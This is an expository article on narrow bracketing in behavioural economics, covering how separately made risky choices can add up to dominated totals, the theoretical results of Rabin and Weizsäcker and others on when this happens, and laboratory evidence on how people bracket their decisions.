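# Narrow bracketing: how separately made decisions add up to dominated outcomes

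## Separate decisions, combined outcomes and dominance

Narrow bracketing is the habit of making each of several decisions as if the others did not exist. A person who does this may choose sensibly every time and still end up with a combined outcome worse than another that was available. Psychologists and economists have studied the habit mostly in choices about money and risk, but it can occur wherever choices affect one another, as when a diner orders wine without considering the food. A *bracket* is a set of decisions that someone evaluates together. The *total* is the combined outcome of all the choices, for example the sum of what several gambles pay.

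Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, used "choice bracketing" for one hypothesis about why people who pick several snacks in advance choose more variety than people who pick each one on the day. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) made it the general term for findings from many kinds of decision, although the standard example is older than the term.

### Two decisions and four totals

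In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to look at two decisions together and then choose an option in each. The first is between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The second is between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

Taken alone, A is easy to defend. B pays $250 on average (a quarter of $1,000), so choosing A costs $10 of expected money and removes all the risk, and plenty of careful people would pay that. D is about as easy to defend. On average it loses $750, exactly what C loses, and it leaves one chance in four of losing nothing. Many people choose this very pair. But both results go into the same pocket, and the two decisions together offer four totals:

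| Choices | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | a sure loss of $510 | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of +$240, 75% chance of −$760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of +$250, 75% chance of −$750 | −$500 |
| B and D (separate draws) | 6.25% chance of +$1,000, 37.5% chance of $0, 56.25% chance of −$1,000 | −$500 |

A with D and B with C have the same odds, but B with C pays $10 more in every outcome. Nobody who prefers more money to less would choose A with D if they saw the two totals side by side.

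B is D with $1,000 added to each payoff, so both have the same odds and the same $1,000 gap between the good result and the bad one. The person pays $10 to avoid this risk in the first decision, then takes it on in the second without being paid for it. She ends up with the same risk as if she had chosen B and C, but with $10 less.

A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and its *risk premium* is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Someone who prefers A to B has a certainty equivalent for B below $240, so her risk premium is above $10. Someone who prefers D to C has a certainty equivalent for D above −$750, so her risk premium is negative, meaning she prefers the gamble to receiving its expected value for certain. For someone who makes both choices, the same spread of outcomes has a positive risk premium over gains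 and a negative one over losses. The economists Rabin and Weizsäcker base a general theorem on that difference in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*.

Their definition of bracketing starts from a single set of preferences and distinguishes two ways of using it. A narrow bracketer applies her preferences to each menu separately, while a broad bracketer applies the same preferences to the list of all possible combinations. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, write the equivalent for bundles of goods with a utility function u, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. With two menus, M₁ and M₂, the rules are:

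- Narrow: pick x₁ from M₁ to make u(x₁) as high as possible, and pick x₂ from M₂ to make u(x₂) as high as possible.
- Broad: pick x₁ from M₁ and x₂ from M₂ to make u(x₁ + x₂) as high as possible.

Since u is the same function in both rules, a narrow and a broad bracketer can have the same tastes and the same tolerance for risk. Ellis and Freeman describe the narrow bracketer as someone who sees each option correctly but is wrong about the set of outcomes available to her.

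A broad bracketer facing the 1981 problem chooses among the four rows of the table, and she need not choose B with C. If she dislikes risk enough, she will take A with C, a sure loss of $510. If she enjoys risk, she may take B with D. A with D is the only combination that no attitude toward risk would justify.

Broad bracketing, as the term is used in theory, means picking the combination that really is best, and people can fail to do that even when they decide everything at one sitting. The people who answered the 1981 problem had both decisions in front of them and were told to examine both before choosing. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from the popularity of A with D that they had still treated the problem as two separate choices. People can also consider the choices together but misjudge the total. Read and Loewenstein found that people who choose snacks for several days at once plan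 for more variety than they will later want, partly because they treat a long gap between snacks as though it were a short one.

### How bad a total can be

Whether B with C is better than A with D in every case depends on how chance settles the two gambles.

Suppose one draw from a bag of balls decides both gambles, B and D. One ball in four is white, and if a white ball is drawn, B pays $1,000 and D costs nothing. B with C then yields $250, and A with D yields $240. If any other ball is drawn, the results are −$750 and −$760. Either way, a person who chose A with D ends up $10 poorer than if she had chosen B with C. Being worse in every possible case is the clearest way for a combination to be bad, and decision theorists call this relation *statewise dominance*. The term also applies when two options tie in some cases, as long as the better option is never worse and is better in at least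 one case.

Now suppose that each gamble has its own draw, as Rabin and Weizsäcker specify in their version. The chance that D comes out well and B fails is 25% times 75%, or about 19%. When that happens, A with D gains $240 while B with C loses $750, so A with D is no longer worse in every case.

Choosing A with D is still a mistake, because B with C has *first-order stochastic dominance* over it, meaning that B with C gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance for some amount. B with C is certain to come out at −$750 or better, while A with D has only a 25% chance of doing so. B with C also has a 25% chance of reaching $250, which A with D can never reach. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls the rule against such choices extremely modest, since it requires only that a person prefer a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of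 a worse one. By itself, the rule appears to leave her free to be as timid or as reckless as she likes. Some theories of choice permit violations of dominance, but Rabin and Weizsäcker know of none that would permit this one when applied to totals, because B with C has the same distribution as A with D plus a sure $10.

The shortfall can vary with the outcome. In another of their problems, the first decision is between a sure gain of $850 and an even chance of gaining $100 or $1,600. The second is between a sure loss of $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or gaining $100. Someone who refuses the risk in the first decision and accepts it in the second faces an even chance of −$700 or +$950. The opposite choices give an even chance of −$550 or +$950. The good result is the same for both, but the bad result is $150 worse for the first pair of choices, which therefore costs $75 on average.

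The same problem also allows a milder mistake. Taking the sure option both times yields $200 for certain. Accepting only the first gamble yields either −$550 or +$950, which also averages $200 but carries a lot of risk. Anyone averse to risk should prefer the sure $200, though someone who likes risk might not. For the risk-averse person, the gamble gives a *merely suboptimal* total, one that is worse than another available total by some reasonable standards but not by all.

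To call a merely suboptimal total a mistake, an observer has to know how the chooser feels about risk, whereas a dominated total is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less. That is why Rabin and Weizsäcker concentrate on dominated totals, though they acknowledge that narrow bracketers will typically lose something even when they don't violate dominance, and that the number of violations does not reveal how much anyone lost. A count of dominated totals is still good evidence that people bracket narrowly.

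Whether a combined outcome is dominated can also change as the bracket widens. Tarsney gives the case of a young worker choosing a fund for her retirement account. She cares about her net worth at 65, which includes the fund's payout and everything else she owns. He proves that if the uncertainty about everything else is large enough, and independent of the choice, an option with the higher expected value can come to dominate an alternative that it did not dominate on its own. The effect is weaker when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A choice that looks like ordinary caution when one or two decisions are considered alone may therefore be dominated once the rest of the person's affairs are included.

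### A loss that nobody collects

A *money pump* is a series of trades by which someone takes money from a person with inconsistent preferences. The 1981 problem needs no such trader. For example, a farmer can plant a safe crop that earns $240, or a risky one that earns $1,000 in one year out of four and otherwise nothing. She can also spend $750 mending a roof, or leave it and run a 75% chance of $1,000 in damage. If she plants the safe crop and leaves the roof, she has chosen A with D. Nobody designed that combination or gains the $10 she loses by it. The loss is self-inflicted because it results from how she divides up the decisions, when a better total is available to her throughout.

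The farmer's preferences may also be more consistent than those of someone caught in a money pump. The usual victim prefers one thing to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and grouping the choices differently would not remove that cycle. If the farmer ranked all four totals, she might do so consistently and put A with D below B with C, as everyone does, but she never ranks them.

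The two problems are still linked. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti describes who can be led to accept one. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate it for bracketing. If a narrow bracketer is not risk neutral (she does not judge gambles by their average payoff alone), some series of choices between correlated gambles will lead her to choose a dominated combination. Because she ignores the correlations between choices, someone who knew her preferences could trick her. The 1981 problem impresses them because it produces dominated choices even when the gambles are independent, as most risks in life roughly are. Overlooking an unrelated risk takes much less inattention than overlooking one that moves with the risk at hand. They say they did not explore whether people seeking profit would want to exploit this, or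 be able to.

### When deciding separately does no harm

People make most decisions separately, and most of the time this is fine. Suppose someone needs a lamp and a pair of boots. One lamp costs $40 and is worth $60 to her, a gain of $20; a fancier one costs $60 and is worth $75, a gain of $15. One pair of boots costs $90 and is worth $120, a gain of $30; a better pair costs $130 and is worth $150, a gain of $20. Choosing separately, she buys the cheaper lamp and the cheaper boots and is $50 better off. Comparing all four combinations would have led to the same choice, since the other three gain her $45, $40 and $35. The gain from the lamp does not depend on which boots she buys, so choosing the best lamp and the best boots separately gives the best total.

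The result changes if she has only $100 to spend, because each purchase then leaves less money for the other. If she comes to the lamp first, she buys it, has $60 left and cannot afford either pair of boots. She ends up $20 better off, when buying the boots alone would have made her $30 better off.

The value of a combination can also differ from the sum of the values of its parts even when money is not short. Read and Loewenstein give the examples of choosing a wine to go with the main course and a tie to match a jacket. They attribute the advantage of making choices together to goods that complement or substitute for one another. Ellis and Freeman make the corresponding point about economic models, nearly all of which leave out some of the decisions a real person faces. Leaving out a decision does no harm if its options neither complement nor substitute for those in the decisions the model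 includes.

Gambles for money usually fail that test, because a dollar won in one decision exactly offsets a dollar lost in the other. A risk-neutral person can still decide separately without harm, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. She takes B because $250 is more than $240 and is indifferent between C and D, so she never chooses A with D. For someone whose willingness to bear a risk depends on what else she stands to win or lose, the two decisions are connected even when the draws are independent.

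## Why separate evaluation of gambles leads to dominated totals

The person who chooses A with D in the 1981 problem avoids risk when she stands to gain and seeks it when she stands to lose. That reversal makes the mistake easy to see, but narrow bracketing can produce a dominated total without it. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this can happen whenever the amount a narrow bracketer would pay to avoid a given risk depends on how much guaranteed money comes with it. It probably does for most people, since laboratory studies of lottery choices suggest that the average person minds a $100 risk less when she is sure of several hundred dollars anyway.

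### A chooser who always dislikes risk

Suppose someone values a gain of x dollars at √x and ranks gambles by the average of these values. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so she dislikes every risk.

She can take a sure $26 or flip a coin for $0 or $100. The coin flip has an average value of (0 + 10)/2 = 5, the same as a sure $25, so she takes the $26. In a separate decision, she can take a sure $347 or flip another coin for $300 or $400. Using square roots again, this coin flip has an average value of about (17.32 + 20)/2 = 18.66, the same as a sure $348.20, so she flips the coin.

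She ends up with $326 or $426. If she had flipped for $0 or $100 and taken the sure $347, she would have had $347 or $447 at the same odds, which is $21 more in each case.

Both coin flips carry the same risk, since a fair coin decides whether she gets an extra $100. She gives up $24 in expected value to avoid this risk when the amounts are small ($50 minus $26), but refuses to give up $3 to avoid it when they are large ($350 minus $347). She therefore pays $24 to remove one risk when she could have removed the other for $3.

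A broad bracketer with the same square-root values would accept both coin flips. Their total pays $300, $400 or $500, and she finds it as good as a sure $396.80. Her certainty equivalent for the narrow bracketer's total is $374.30. By her valuation, narrow bracketing costs about $22.50, slightly more than the $21 loss that anyone who prefers more money would recognize.

### The general argument

The same construction works for any gamble whose risk premium changes when its payoffs move up or down together. Let L be a gamble, and let L⁺ be the same gamble with a fixed sum s added to every payoff. Suppose that the risk premium of L⁺ is larger than that of L by more than d dollars. Writing CE for the certainty equivalent and e for a very small amount, offer the chooser two independent decisions:

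- L⁺, or a sure payment of CE(L⁺) + e
- L, or a sure payment of CE(L) − e

Deciding separately, she takes the sure payment over L⁺ and takes L over the other sure payment, so her total is L + CE(L⁺) + e. The opposite choices would give her L⁺ + CE(L) − e. Since L⁺ is just L with s added, the opposite choices have the same odds and pay more in every outcome by

s + CE(L) − CE(L⁺) − 2e.

A certainty equivalent is the expected value minus the risk premium, and the expected values of the two gambles differ by s. The expression therefore reduces to the risk premium of L⁺ minus the risk premium of L, minus 2e. The premiums differ by more than d, so if e is small enough, she gives up at least d. If adding s lowers the risk premium, as it does for the square-root chooser, the same argument works with L and L⁺ swapped.

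This is Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 1. In the square-root example, the risk premiums are $25 and about $1.80. Sure payments closer to her certainty equivalents could therefore cost her almost $23.20.

The proof assumes only that she can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. She need not maximize expected utility, so the result also covers people who give small probabilities too much weight.

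The proposition shows that a harmful pair of decisions exists. Rabin and Weizsäcker do not estimate how often people face such a pair, but a person who makes many varied decisions needs to face only one for her overall total to be dominated.

### The exception for constant absolute risk aversion

To be safe from this construction, a narrow bracketer must have risk premiums that never change when a fixed sum is added to a gamble. Among people who maximize expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) meet that condition. For a risk-averse person, CARA means a utility function of the form u(x) = −e^(−rx), where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. Her certainty equivalent for a gamble X is

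CE(X) = −(1/r) × log of the average of e^(−rX).

If every payoff rises by s, the average inside the logarithm is multiplied by e^(−rs), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly s. The family also includes the straight-line utility of risk-neutral people and the utility functions of risk seekers, for whom r is negative.

No other utility function has this property. For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half the variance multiplied by −u″/u′, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion. If adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes the premium, this measure must equal the same number r at every amount of money. The only increasing functions for which it is constant are exponential and linear.

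A CARA chooser cannot make the dominated pair of choices in the square-root example, for any r. She values the flip for $300 or $400 at $300 more than the flip for $0 or $100. If she prefers a sure $26 to the smaller flip, she values the larger flip at less than $326 and takes the sure $347 instead. With r = 0.01, for example, her certainty equivalents are $37.99 and $337.99. Unlike the square-root chooser, she therefore takes the smaller flip and the sure $347, for a total of $347 or $447.

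Deciding separately is also safe for her when the other decisions add gambles to her total, provided the draws are independent. The average of e^(−r(X+Y)) is then the average of e^(−rX) multiplied by the average of e^(−rY), and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Her certainty equivalent for the total is therefore the sum of her certainty equivalents for the parts, so choosing the best option in each decision gives her the best total.

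This exception may cover few real people. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree that CARA is not the best description of people's preferences. However, they caution that most estimates of risk attitudes already assume that people ignore income from outside the experiment.

### Safe preferences outside expected utility

Rabin and Weizsäcker left open which preferences keep a narrow bracketer safe from dominated totals if the person does not maximize expected utility. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) answered this for independent gambles with bounded payoffs in *Monotone Additive Statistics*. They studied rules that assign each gamble a number, never rank a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, and assign the sum of two independent gambles the sum of their numbers. Every such rule is a weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents with different values of r,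 possibly including the gamble's lowest and highest payoffs as extreme cases. Given mild conditions on the preferences, these are the only rules that a narrow bracketer can follow without risking a dominated total.

Such a rule allows behavior that may look inconsistent. Suppose someone values each gamble at the midpoint between the certainty equivalents of a CARA risk avoider with r = 0.02 and a CARA risk seeker with r = −0.02. She would pay about $1.77 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and the same to remove a 1% chance of losing $100. She will buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy at $1.50 each, although each has an expected payout of only $1. Her attitude to risk depends on the shape of the gamble, but it does not change when a fixed sum is added to every payoff, and narrow bracketing does her no harm with independent gambles.

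Outside expected utility, dominated totals can arise even if risk premiums stay the same when every payoff shifts by the same amount. Mu and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks gambles by their medians. Adding $300 to every payoff adds $300 to the median, but the median of the sum of two independent gambles need not equal the sum of their medians. Suppose she chooses between a 51% chance of $2, otherwise nothing, and a 49% chance of $100, otherwise $1. She takes the first gamble, because its median is $2 and the other's is $1. In a separate decision, she prefers a 60% chance of $1 to a sure 50 cents. Together, her choices give her a 51% chance of at least $2 and a 31% chance of at least $3. If she had taken the gamble with the $100 prize and kept her second choice, those chances would have been 80% and 49%, and her chance of reaching any other amount would have been at least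 as high.

Neither gamble in her first decision dominates the other until the independent gamble is added. Mu and colleagues prove that if every CARA chooser, from the most risk-averse to the most risk-seeking, strictly prefers one gamble to another, then adding some independent gamble to both makes the preferred one dominant. A narrow bracketer who chooses against this unanimous preference therefore risks a dominated total, depending on what other gambles she holds.

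A safe narrow bracketer must also use the same rule in every bracket. Suppose someone is risk neutral about her hobby but has CARA preferences with r = 0.01 about her pay. Either rule would be safe if she used it throughout. At work, she takes a sure $39 over a coin flip for $0 or $100. In her hobby, she turns down a sure $49 for an identical flip. She ends up with $39 or $139, when the opposite choices would have given her $49 or $149.

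### How much one pair of decisions can cost

In Proposition 2, Rabin and Weizsäcker relate the possible loss to K, which measures how far a person's preferences are from CARA. For each CARA curve, the largest horizontal gap between it and the graph of her utility function, over some range of payoffs, is an amount of money. K is the smallest of these amounts, the gap for the best-fitting CARA curve.

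Suppose she maximizes expected utility and her utility function is smooth and increasing. Then for any amount below K, some pair of independent decisions can cost her at least that much. Each decision need only be a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with two outcomes, with all amounts inside the chosen range.

K measures the fit of the best CARA curve, so the utility function must reach a distance of K from that curve at four or more points, on alternating sides. Otherwise, bending or shifting the curve would improve the fit. Between these points, Rabin and Weizsäcker construct two gambles and show that at least one can be moved along the range so that its risk premium changes by K or more. The result then follows from Proposition 1.

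They applied this to a utility function estimated from the hypothetical choices of a representative sample of Americans. For payoffs between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500, K was $183.40. They conclude that the typical person could be led to lose that much in a single pair of decisions. Someone would have to design an unfavorable pair around that person's preferences, so the figure is a poor guide to losses in ordinary life. The estimate also assumes that everyone in the sample has the same utility function.

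For most utility functions that economists use, K grows without limit as the range of payoffs widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker give this result little emphasis because they think people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the stakes are very large.

The possible loss also depends on whether a person values gains alone or as additions to her wealth. If the square-root chooser has $10,000 in savings and applies the square root to her total wealth, her risk premium is about six cents for either coin flip. The two premiums differ by less than a fifth of a cent, so she can lose very little by deciding separately. Large losses from small gambles arise when people value each gain or loss without counting the money they already have, which is itself a form of narrow bracketing.

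### Slightly narrow choosers

People might give some weight to the total and some to each decision by itself. To describe this, Rabin and Weizsäcker use a formula from work by the economists Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler. For two decisions with results x₁ and x₂, the chooser maximizes

w × average of u(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − w) × [average of u(x₁) + average of u(x₂)].

She brackets fully narrowly when the weight w is 0 and comes close to broad bracketing as w approaches 1. By Proposition 3, if u is smooth, increasing and not CARA, some pair of independent decisions leads her to a dominated total for every w below 1, that is, whenever she gives any weight to the separate results.

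Suppose the square-root chooser gives 90% of the weight to the total. She can take a sure $43 or flip for $0 or $100, and she can take a sure $348 or flip for $300 or $400. The formula gives these scores:

| Choices | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $43 and $348 | a sure $391 | 20.32 |
| $43 and the flip for $300 or $400 | $343 or $443 | 20.33 |
| the flip for $0 or $100, and $348 | $348 or $448 | 20.28 |
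| both flips | $300, $400 or $500 | 20.29 |

She takes the $43 and flips for $300 or $400, although reversing both choices would bring her $5 more in each case. The reversal scores 0.11 points higher, after weighting, on the part of the formula that values the total. But her actual choices score 0.16 points higher on the part that values each result separately, because a sure $43 looks much better than a flip that may pay nothing.

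Rabin and Weizsäcker's general proof uses very small coin flips around two amounts at which the chooser's aversion to risk differs. Her valuation of the total affects both decisions in the same way, so it does not cancel the difference that comes from valuing each gamble separately. The loss may be tiny when w is close to 1.

Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, leaves this formula out of his theory. He cites Ellis and Freeman's finding that it best described only about 5% of their subjects. He also argues that people bracket narrowly to save effort, and that computing the weighted average requires valuing the total and then doing more work. If he is right, most of the people at risk bracket fully narrowly, and Proposition 1 already covers them.

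### Gambles that depend on the same event

CARA preferences no longer protect a narrow bracketer when one event decides several gambles. For example, the CARA chooser with r = 0.01 might face two separate decisions about bets on the same coin toss. In the first, she can have a sure $40, or $100 if the coin lands heads. She values the bet at $37.99, so she takes the $40. In the second, she can have another sure $40, or $100 if the coin lands tails, and she takes the $40 for the same reason. She now has $80, but the two bets together would have paid $100 however the coin landed. In each decision she gave up $10 of expected money to avoid a risk that the other bet would have canceled.

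Anyone who values each bet at less than $50 will make this mistake if the sure payments are close enough to her certainty equivalent. Someone who values each bet at more than $50 makes the opposite mistake, turning down two sure payments of slightly more than $50 each and ending up with only $100. This is why de Finetti's Dutch book theorem, as restated for bracketing, applies to every narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral. Rabin and Weizsäcker compare it to a theorem in finance that if a market offers no riskless profits, its prices look as though risk-neutral traders had set them.

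Their restatement builds on Diecidue and Wakker's *Dutch Books* (2002). Modern versions of de Finetti's argument often describe a game in which a bookmaker and a bettor move in turn, so the bettor may have strategic reasons to accept or refuse a bet. Diecidue and Wakker replace the game with a condition on one person's preferences at one time, which suits narrow bracketing because it needs no opponent. Two bets offset each other if one pays more in a case where the other pays less. Diecidue and Wakker also show that if the condition applies only to bets that never offset each other, it no longer requires people to use ordinary probabilities that add up. The heads and tails bets do offset each other, since each pays exactly when the other fails.

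Zhang distinguishes narrow bracketing from neglecting correlation. In his account, a narrow bracketer may fully understand how the gambles are related and still decide on each one in isolation. A person who neglects correlation combines the gambles but treats them as independent. She would think that the heads and tails bets together have one chance in four of paying nothing and one in four of paying $200. With r = 0.01, she would value them at about $76 and prefer the sure $80, so in this case the two mistakes lead to the same loss.

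Narrow bracketing and correlation neglect can lead to different choices when the draws are independent. Someone who neglects correlation then works out the correct total and avoids choosing A with D in the 1981 problem, while a narrow bracketer may still choose that pair. Dominated totals from independent gambles are therefore better evidence of narrow bracketing than dominated totals from correlated ones.

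In *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, Vorjohann (2023) treats correlation neglect as the central flaw in narrow decisions. In her model, the chooser evaluates each bracket as if everything outside it stayed at a familiar reference point, then adds up the results. She recognizes that this ignores interactions between outcomes as well as correlations between risks. When the gambles are independent and for money, only ignoring the interactions can do harm.

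### When separate values add up

Complementary goods and independent gambles can both cause trouble for a narrow bracketer, and the reason is the same. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, express it as a condition on what things are worth in money. Let M(X) be the most that someone would pay for X. Narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices only if

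M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y)

for every X and Y that she might choose.

Whenever the condition fails, there will be prices at which deciding separately leads to different purchases than deciding jointly. Suppose a shopper values a printer alone at $20, a cartridge alone at $5, and the two together at $100. If the printer costs $30 and the cartridge $15, she refuses each one separately and misses a gain of $55. If two things are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, she can buy too much. For example, she might value one umbrella at $12 and two at $15, but buy two in separate decisions at $10 each, paying $20 in total.

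For work and other goods, the condition is very strict. A worker meets it if she will do one more task for each extra dollar, however many she has already done, but not if she wants more money per task as she gets tired. The condition is weaker when the decisions have less in common. Suppose one decision settles all of a person's work, another settles all her food, and both involve money. She then needs only to value money at a constant rate and to have a taste for food that does not depend on her work.

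For gambles, Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that the condition implies expected utility, and CARA when wealth can vary continuously. Their proof does not fit that conclusion, because it splits a gamble into parts that pay in different events and assumes that the values of these parts add up. For example, a sure $100 splits into $100 on heads and $100 on tails. The CARA chooser values each part at $37.99, for a total of $75.98 rather than $100, so CARA preferences fail the condition. Mu and colleagues note that expected value is the only rule of this kind that adds up for all pairs of gambles, including correlated ones. If only independent gambles must add up, weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents also qualify. CARA alone follows only if the gambles are independent and people maximize expected utility.

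### Wider brackets

People may also combine some decisions and keep others apart. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model someone with several sources of income, such as a salary, investments and rent. She sorts the sources into brackets, finds her certainty equivalent for the combined income in each bracket, and adds these up:

value = CE(income in bracket 1) + CE(income in bracket 2) + …

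Adding certainty equivalents keeps mistakes about risk separate from other effects of bracketing. Some models, including Vorjohann's and one from work on the limits of computation, add utilities instead. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the chooser in such a model prefers $1 from each of two sources to $2 from one of them, even though both options give a sure $2. In Ke and Zhang's model, which adds certainty equivalents, the chooser is indifferent between the two options.

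Ke and Zhang prove that a person respects dominance in every case, including when her incomes are correlated, only if she chooses as someone with a single bracket would. A risk-neutral person does this even if she makes each decision separately. If all the income sources are independent, a person with several brackets can also respect dominance, provided she has the same constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) preferences in each bracket.

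Widening the brackets partway gives partial protection against dominated totals. Suppose someone considers her investments and rent together but her salary separately, and no coarser grouping would describe her choices equally well. She will never pick a dominated total when only her investments and rent are at stake, but she may when a choice involves her salary and investments. In general, her choices respect dominance over a group of sources exactly when those sources all lie in one bracket. Merging brackets can therefore only increase the range of choices in which she is sure to avoid dominated totals.

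Narrow brackets can also make the number of sources matter when it should not. Suppose the square-root chooser faces two independent coin flips, each for $0 or $100, from two sources that she brackets separately. She values each flip at $25 and the pair at $50. If a single source pays the sum of the two flips, she has a one-in-four chance of nothing, a one-in-two chance of $100 and a one-in-four chance of $200, which she values at about $72.90. She would choose this single source over the two separate flips plus a sure $20 from a third source, because she values that package at only $70, although it has the same odds and pays $20 more in every outcome. Ke and Zhang show that, among people whose aversion to risk falls as the amounts rise, those with finer brackets have a stronger preference for getting their gains from a single source.

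## Laboratory tests of whether people combine their decisions

Most of the early evidence that people bracket narrowly comes from the 1981 problem. When Tversky and Kahneman posed it with large imaginary stakes, 73% of people chose A with D, the dominated pair. With small real stakes, 60% did. Ellis and Freeman recount that when Tversky and Kahneman offered people a direct choice between the combined outcomes of A with D and those of B with C, everyone took the better one.

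### The 1981 problem repeated

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment at University College London with 190 people, mostly students. In the small-stakes versions they divided the amounts by 100 and used pounds, so A was a sure gain of £2.40. They wanted losses to feel real, so they emailed participants a day ahead to promise £22 for turning up, and in the paid versions they took any losses out of that money. Each person saw one of four versions:

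| Version | People | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, small real stakes | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Two decisions, small imaginary stakes | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Two decisions, large imaginary stakes | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| One choice among the four totals, small real stakes | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

With real money, 28% of participants chose the dominated pair, but nobody did when a single choice showed the totals for all four pairs. Chance could easily explain the difference between the results for real and hypothetical small stakes.

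When real money was at stake, participants chose A with D less than half as often as Tversky and Kahneman found, but that doesn't mean they were combining the decisions. About half of them gambled in the first decision, where most people in 1981 had taken the sure gain, and anyone who gambles there avoids A with D whether or not she combines the decisions. The figures for B with C are more informative. Only 11% chose that pair when they had to add up the results themselves, compared with 38% when they could see the totals.

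Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using imaginary stakes of hundreds of dollars. In the 1981 problem, 66% chose A with D, compared with 6% of those who saw the four totals instead. In the problem with a sure gain of $850, described earlier, the combined display cut dominated choices from 40% to about 3%.

Showing people the totals worked much less well in another problem. The first decision was between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. The second was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing. Someone who declines the first gamble and accepts the second faces an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. The opposite choices give an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Half of the respondents chose the first, dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 29% still chose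 it when they saw the totals.

Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation and offer two guesses that they call bad. One is that the dominated total has fewer amounts to think about, and the other is that a $1,000 loss may look larger beside a small gain. The reason isn't narrow bracketing, because these people had nothing left to combine. Some people who chose the dominated pair in separate decisions may have done so for the same unknown reason, so the 50% probably overstates the effect of bracketing in this problem.

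The survey also has evidence that does not depend on counting dominated pairs. In one problem, the first decision guaranteed a gain of at least $1,000 and the second could lose at most $1,000, so nobody could lose money overall. Even so, 67% gambled in the second decision rather than accept a sure loss of $500. If they were thinking about totals, they must have liked taking risks with their gains, but when respondents saw the totals in the $850 problem, 72% chose a sure $200 over riskier alternatives.

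Two randomly assigned groups faced the same two problems, but each group saw the combined display for a different problem. Broad bracketers would have chosen the same way in both groups. For each undominated set of answers, Rabin and Weizsäcker compared how often the two groups gave it and took the lower figure. They added up these figures and concluded that broad bracketers could have made at most 33% of the choices, whatever the mix of risk attitudes among them.

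Their best-known estimate is that 89% of decisions are narrow. It comes from a statistical model in which some people bracket narrowly and the others broadly, but everyone has the same utility function and sometimes chooses at random. They acknowledge that the shared utility function is a very strong assumption. The estimate stayed at 89% when they gave the narrow and broad groups separate functions, though everyone within a group still had the same tastes. Without such assumptions, the survey supports the weaker conclusion that at least two-thirds of the choices were not broad.

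The estimated share of broad bracketers varied little with education or mathematical skill. The model classified 21% of men and no women as broad bracketers, but men were also more willing to gamble over losses, and men and women chose dominated pairs about equally often.

### A test that narrow bracketing could fail

Ellis and Freeman point out a weakness in all experiments of this type. Choosing A with D rules out broad bracketing, but no answer to the 1981 problem can rule out narrow bracketing, because each of the four pairs would suit a narrow bracketer with some attitude to risk. For example, A with C fits both someone who avoids risk in each decision separately and someone who adds everything up and wants a guaranteed total. Researchers therefore can't tell from this problem how people bracket if they avoid the dominated pair. With real money at stake, 72% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's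 participants avoided it, as did 68% in a later experiment by the economists Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger.

Ellis and Freeman let people divide a budget instead of picking one of two options, and they used the same budget in more than one decision. A narrow bracketer has to divide a repeated budget the same way each time, whatever other decisions accompany it. If someone divides it differently, the experimenter can reject narrow bracketing for that person without estimating how much they dislike risk.

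They ran three experiments with 302 students at two Canadian laboratories. Each student made five decisions on paper, two of which had two parts. A cover sheet gave the number of parts, and a quiz beforehand checked that students could work out their payment from both parts. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid students for the sum of its parts, so the five decisions did not affect one another.

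In one decision about risk, students had 10 tokens to spend in one account and 16 in another, and a single die roll determined the payoffs from both. In the first account, each token bought either $1 if the roll was low (1 to 3) or $1.20 if it was high (4 to 6). In the second, each token bought $1 on either a low or a high roll, as the student chose. The most common response was to put 4 tokens on low and 6 on high in the first account, and 8 on each in the second. This combination pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one.

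Tokens bet on a high roll earn more in the first account, so it makes sense to bet on high there and on low in the second. A student who put all 10 tokens on high in the first account and 12 of the 16 on low in the second would get $12 or $16, depending on the roll. A broad bracketer who dislikes risk would instead put 14 of the 16 on low and collect a sure $14. Only one of the 99 students came close to doing that.

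The first account appeared again in two other decisions, once alone and once paired with a different account, and the second account also appeared alone. Allowing for one misplaced token, 44 of the 99 students divided every repeated budget the same way each time, as a narrow bracketer would. Someone choosing at random would have had a 0.4% chance of doing this. With the same allowance, only 8 students avoided dominated totals in both two-part decisions. Ellis and Freeman calculated that about 7% of random choosers would have done so.

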